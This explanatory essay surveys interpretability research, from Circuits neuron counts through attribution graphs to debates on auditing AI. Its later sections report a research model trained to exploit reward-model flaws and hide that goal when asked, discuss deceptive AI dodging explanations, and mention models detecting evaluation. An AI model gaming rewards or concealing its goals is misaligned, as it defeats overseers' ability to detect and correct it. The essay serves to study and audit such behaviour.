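Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questioned whether the "black box problem" was as important as people assumed. Krishnan argued that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as decisions that are justified or don't discriminate, and that treating it as the goal makes them overlook other ways to achieve those ends.

Some of the tools' own results support this. For example, error counts from LIT were enough to reveal gender bias. A lender can likewise compare rejection rates and errors across groups of applicants.

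But such tests find only the problems that somebody thinks to look for. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) noted that test data often leave out situations a system will meet in use, and that a model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. In the COVID-19 study, tests at new hospitals showed that the networks were unreliable, but the researchers needed saliency maps and edited X-rays to find out that the networks relied partly on letters at the edge of the image. Krishnan is probably right that many people who ask for an explanation need an audit, but engineers who have to repair a model still need to know what went wrong.

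Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, is also relaxed about the problem. Sarkar argues that explanations may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, but that people can use a model even when both the model and the explanation are incorrect. That may be acceptable for film recommendations but is harder to accept for parole decisions.

### How the diagnosis has aged

In 2022, Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works, mostly on the internal workings of networks, and judged the research "largely unproductive". They said researchers often presented guesses as conclusions, showed only their best examples, and tested methods on networks too small to matter in practice. They recommended trying to explain neurons or tasks chosen at random, or chosen by an opponent to be difficult. They also wrote that the field was maturing and that several techniques had proved useful for finding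 and fixing faults.

In their survey, Casper and his colleagues paid little attention to Kuhn's question and wanted tools that engineers could use. The field still had no widely accepted benchmarks, so they supported a test in which one person plants a flaw in a network and another tries to find it. Olah's team had used a similar "auditing game", in which a researcher might alter a network so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Casper ran such a test with other colleagues in 2023. The tools did poorly, but the test was a step forward because researchers could now measure that failure.

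Researchers still make the arguments of 2020. Afful and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* described a lack of agreed standards or frameworks in 2025, and Cammarata reopened the dispute over meaningful features in 2026.

Large laboratories have moved towards judging tools by their usefulness. For example, Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and Anthropic's team turned towards near-term safety work. People can agree to test a tool against a simpler method on a practical task without first agreeing on a definition of interpretability, but the method that performs better may not explain how the network works.

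## How far were the tools from understanding a whole network?

The simplest way to measure how much of a network people understand is to count neurons. InceptionV1 has about 10,000, if each feature map counts as one. In 2020 the Circuits group sorted the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families, such as detectors for curves, fur and colour contrasts. That was about a tenth of the network, and the easiest tenth, because circuits near the input are only a few layers deep. The group wrote whole articles about some of these neurons but spent only a few minutes on others. It suspected that some families were real categories and others just convenient groupings, and it could find no simple description for many neurons in the fifth layer. Olah and colleagues were right when they wrote that they had only scratched the surface.

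GPT-3 is far larger. Brown and colleagues reported that it represents each token as a vector of 12,288 numbers, and that each of its 96 layers has four times that many ordinary neurons:

neurons per layer = 4 × 12,288 = 49,152
neurons in total = 96 × 49,152 = 4,718,592

GPT-3 has about 470 times as many neurons as InceptionV1. At ten minutes per neuron, one person working full-time could look at all of InceptionV1 in under a year, but would need nearly 400 years for GPT-3. Ten minutes is optimistic, since researchers spent months on ten curve detectors.

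Each GPT-3 neuron also has more connections to study, with 12,288 incoming weights and 12,288 outgoing ones. Across all the neurons, these weights make up about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion parameters. Most of the rest belong to the attention heads, which a count of neurons leaves out.

### What a label leaves out

Counting labelled neurons overstates how well we understand a network. By 2023 GPT-4 had written a label for every neuron in GPT-2, but only about one label in 300 predicted its neuron's activations well. A label can also be nearly right but misleading. Network Dissection, an automated method that compares neurons with labelled photographs, matched one early InceptionV1 neuron to cats, but the neuron seems to detect whiskers that point left.

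Even a correct label doesn't explain how a neuron works. Another early neuron, for example, responds to black-and-white pictures. Nearly all its large weights are negative and connect it to neurons that detect colours, so it roughly computes "none of these colours is present". Nobody could learn this from the label "black and white", which would equally fit a neuron that detected shades of grey.

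Reading only the large weights can also go wrong. Suppose a neuron has three weights of 1, which a researcher understands, and 1,000 weights of magnitude 0.01, which nobody has examined. If every input is 1, the large weights contribute 3. The small ones contribute 10 if they are all positive, but typically only about 0.3 in either direction if their signs are random. The researcher can't tell which without checking the small weights.

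Small errors may also add up from layer to layer. If an account of each layer is right 95% of the time, and one mistake anywhere spoils the result, an account of the whole network is right this often:

InceptionV1, 22 layers: 0.95²² ≈ 32%
GPT-3, 96 layers: 0.95⁹⁶ ≈ 0.7%

This calculation is pessimistic because many real errors would cancel out or make no difference. But an account that works well for one layer could still be a poor guide to the whole network.

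A reader of the essay by Olah and colleagues raised a different worry by comparing networks to Conway's Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Anyone can predict what a single square will do next, but predicting the whole grid takes a lot of computing. Someone might likewise understand every neuron in a network and still have to run it to find out what it will do. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about circuits. The Game of Life lends their view some support, because it contains larger moving patterns that people can follow without tracking each square.

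### What safety researchers wanted

Some of the strongest demand for a full understanding came from people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, an essay from 2019, lists four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could help, starting with the most important:

1. Developers could audit a system before releasing it. If they found that it had learned something dangerous, they could throw it away and try again.
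2. Researchers could design systems deliberately, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scored best. They would then have a better idea of how each system might fail.
3. Training could reward a network for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself, much as teachers ask students to show their work.
4. People could use networks as microscopes. They would train a network only to predict data, look inside to see what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves.

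The fourth use can work with a very partial understanding of the network. Biologists did something similar when they used BPNet to study how proteins attach to DNA. But Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI systems that act on their own. The third use is inherently risky because a network trained to look good through a particular tool may learn to make that tool give misleading results.

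Auditing is the most demanding, because an auditor has to find problems that nobody suspects. Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with the auditing game. One researcher secretly changes a network. A second researcher gets only the changed network and has to work out exactly what the first one did, using interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. This is much harder than the tests that gave attribution methods a picture already containing the trigger. It is still easier than auditing a system that actively tries to deceive the auditor, and the essay doesn't promise that the tools will work in that case.

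A more ambitious hope was exact transparency, the ability to read everything a network knows from its weights. With it, a company training an AI to run a paperclip factory could see that the AI had started learning about biological weapons and shut it down before it learned enough to be dangerous. By 2021 even people who found this idea attractive said researchers were nowhere near achieving it.

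### Would better networks be easier to understand?

Olah believed a very thorough understanding was possible, and saw this belief as one of the biggest differences between himself and others in AI safety. He imagined a kind of reverse compiler that would turn a network into code people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network.

Olah also had a theory about how the difficulty of interpreting networks would change as they improved. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they represent muddled versions instead. More capable networks would have clearer concepts, up to around human level. Beyond that, their concepts might stay clear but become alien to people. His example was that InceptionV1 was easier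 to interpret than the older AlexNet, but this is weak evidence for a trend that would have to continue all the way to AGI.

Other people in AI safety thought such optimism was premature. One sceptic argued that having people read a reverse-compiled network and comment on its reasoning throughout training would be far too expensive, and that competing companies would release their systems anyway. A defender replied that if AI improves gradually, ordinary engineering practices will probably work, and tools for looking inside a system are among the first things an engineer would want. The defender agreed that such tools were unlikely to prove a system safe, or to be enough if AI improved suddenly. The sceptic then accepted that the tools might help people notice a problem, and objected only to the idea that they would solve it.

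Another defender argued that an explanation that is wrong a few per cent of the time might be good enough, since engineers build safe bridges with approximate physics. But a deceptive AI, unlike a bridge, might look for the cases that the explanation gets wrong. The defender later accepted that the argument could fail for such a system.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested part of Olah's theory in 2023, when they asked people to predict the responses of neurons in nine vision networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. The two newest designs were harder to interpret than InceptionV1.

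The scores also depended on the test being easy. People who saw only generated images did little better than guessing when the two photographs they had to choose between were slightly less extreme. The neurons people understood best in the easy version weren't reliably the ones they understood best in the harder version.

This is good evidence that larger vision networks do not automatically have clearer neurons. It is weaker evidence against Olah's theory, which was about concepts, because a network can spread a concept over several neurons and Zimmermann and colleagues tested neurons one at a time. They also did not test AlexNet or any network nearly as large as GPT-3.

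They also estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per neuron, testing a model the size of GPT-3 would cost about $17 million. A large AI company could afford that, but it would learn only how well people can guess what excites each neuron, not what the neurons compute together.

### Attribution graphs

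In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model's internal features combine to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They worked as follows:

1. Train a second network to reproduce the effect of the model's neurons using features that are easier to read, with few active at once. For Haiku, they used 30 million features.
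2. Run the model on a prompt. Copy its attention patterns, and add a correction wherever the second network gets an activation wrong.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, and remove those that matter little. The result is an attribution graph.
4. Group related features by hand, and give each group a name.
5. Suppress or boost some of the features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

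In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step. But the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step chain wasn't the whole mechanism.

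Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they said, they had found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs don't explain the corrections in step 2, or why an attention head attends to one word rather than another. In one example, a user asked the model to work out the cosine of a large number and suggested an answer. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from that answer to invent a matching calculation, but not why the model attended to the suggestion.

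An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, whereas a correct account of a curve detector covers every photograph. But a trained researcher could usually understand a graph in outline in only one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another estimate of coverage. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The various projects measured quite different things:

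| Network | What researchers counted | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Neurons they had sorted into families | 1,056 of about 10,000 | 11% |
| GPT-2 | Neurons with a label from GPT-4 | All 307,200 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | Neurons whose label predicted activations well | Just over 1,000 of 307,200 | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Features they had found | Over 30 million of perhaps a billion or more | About 3% at most |
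| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts that gave satisfying insight | Not stated | About 25% |

The percentages aren't comparable, and none of them measures how much of a network anyone understood. The figure for Sonnet is especially uncertain because its denominator is a guess. If single neurons are as readable as some researchers argued in 2026, a billion may be the wrong target.

### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

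Anthropic has also played a version of the auditing game with a language model. Amodei writes that a "red team" deliberately gave the model a fault and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of the teams made good use of interpretability tools.

For this experiment, Marks and colleagues had trained the model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. The documents said, for example, that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them and to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws. It then began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also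 penalised it for mentioning the flaws, so it kept the goal secret when asked.

Lindsey and colleagues later looked for this goal inside the model. One feature that represented the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the 100 after they removed the formatting that marked the text as a conversation. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of an extra verse at the end of a poem from about 48% to 12%. The results for the chocolate habit were less clear. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, the features for the hidden goal contributed only weakly to the answer "chocolate", and other pathways contributed more. Suppressing the goal features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

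Lindsey and colleagues already knew the goal, so their results show that the tools can explain a known problem. The blue teams' success is better evidence that an unknown one can be found. But Olah's version allowed only interpretability tools, and only some of the successful blue teams found them useful, so their success doesn't show that the tools would have been enough on their own.

An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues warned of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss important safety-relevant computation, and said that a clean result should change people's minds only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that an audit catches 30% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

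(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%

If the audit caught 99% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. The value of an audit therefore depends heavily on its detection rate, which nobody knows for problems that researchers didn't plant.

### How reliable could the tools become?

Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In 2025 he strongly expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive first, possibly in 2026 or 2027.

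Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied to this kind of argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Many people in AI safety, once including Nanda, had reasoned that a deceptive AI could easily say the right things but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda now thought they were holding interpretability to a lower standard than other methods. Testing a model from the outside has deep flaws, but so do the tools for looking inside, which make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. He expected neither approach to become highly reliable (for example, a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe) for AI far more capable than people, though he was less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems took over the research.

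It is hard to prove that something is absent from a model. If researchers find no sign of deception in the 99% of a model that they understand, deception could still be in the other 1%. A reader of Nanda's essay suggested running only the part that people understand. That would be an elegant solution if that part worked well on its own, but another reader estimated that existing explanations captured at most 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they tried to explain. Tests of sparse autoencoders also showed that replacing part of a model with an approximation has so far made the model perform worse.

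Nanda still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several, alongside methods such as reading a model's written reasoning or setting traps for the model. An extra check can help a lot if it misses different problems from the others. Two checks that each miss 20% of problems will together miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but 20% if they miss exactly the same problems.

Later that year, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that his team would no longer aim for a complete understanding of models and would instead choose work that it could test on current ones. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being evaluated. In that research, adding a chosen direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

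In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to estimate how well a part of a given size can approximate a language model's full output. They found that computation in various models falls into two phases, and that the small parts able to reproduce some of the output are mostly in the early layers. If a small part is enough for a particular question, researchers have much less to explain, though they still have to work out what that part does.

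Other measurements from 2026 are less encouraging. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, 29 times as many as InceptionV1 has in total.
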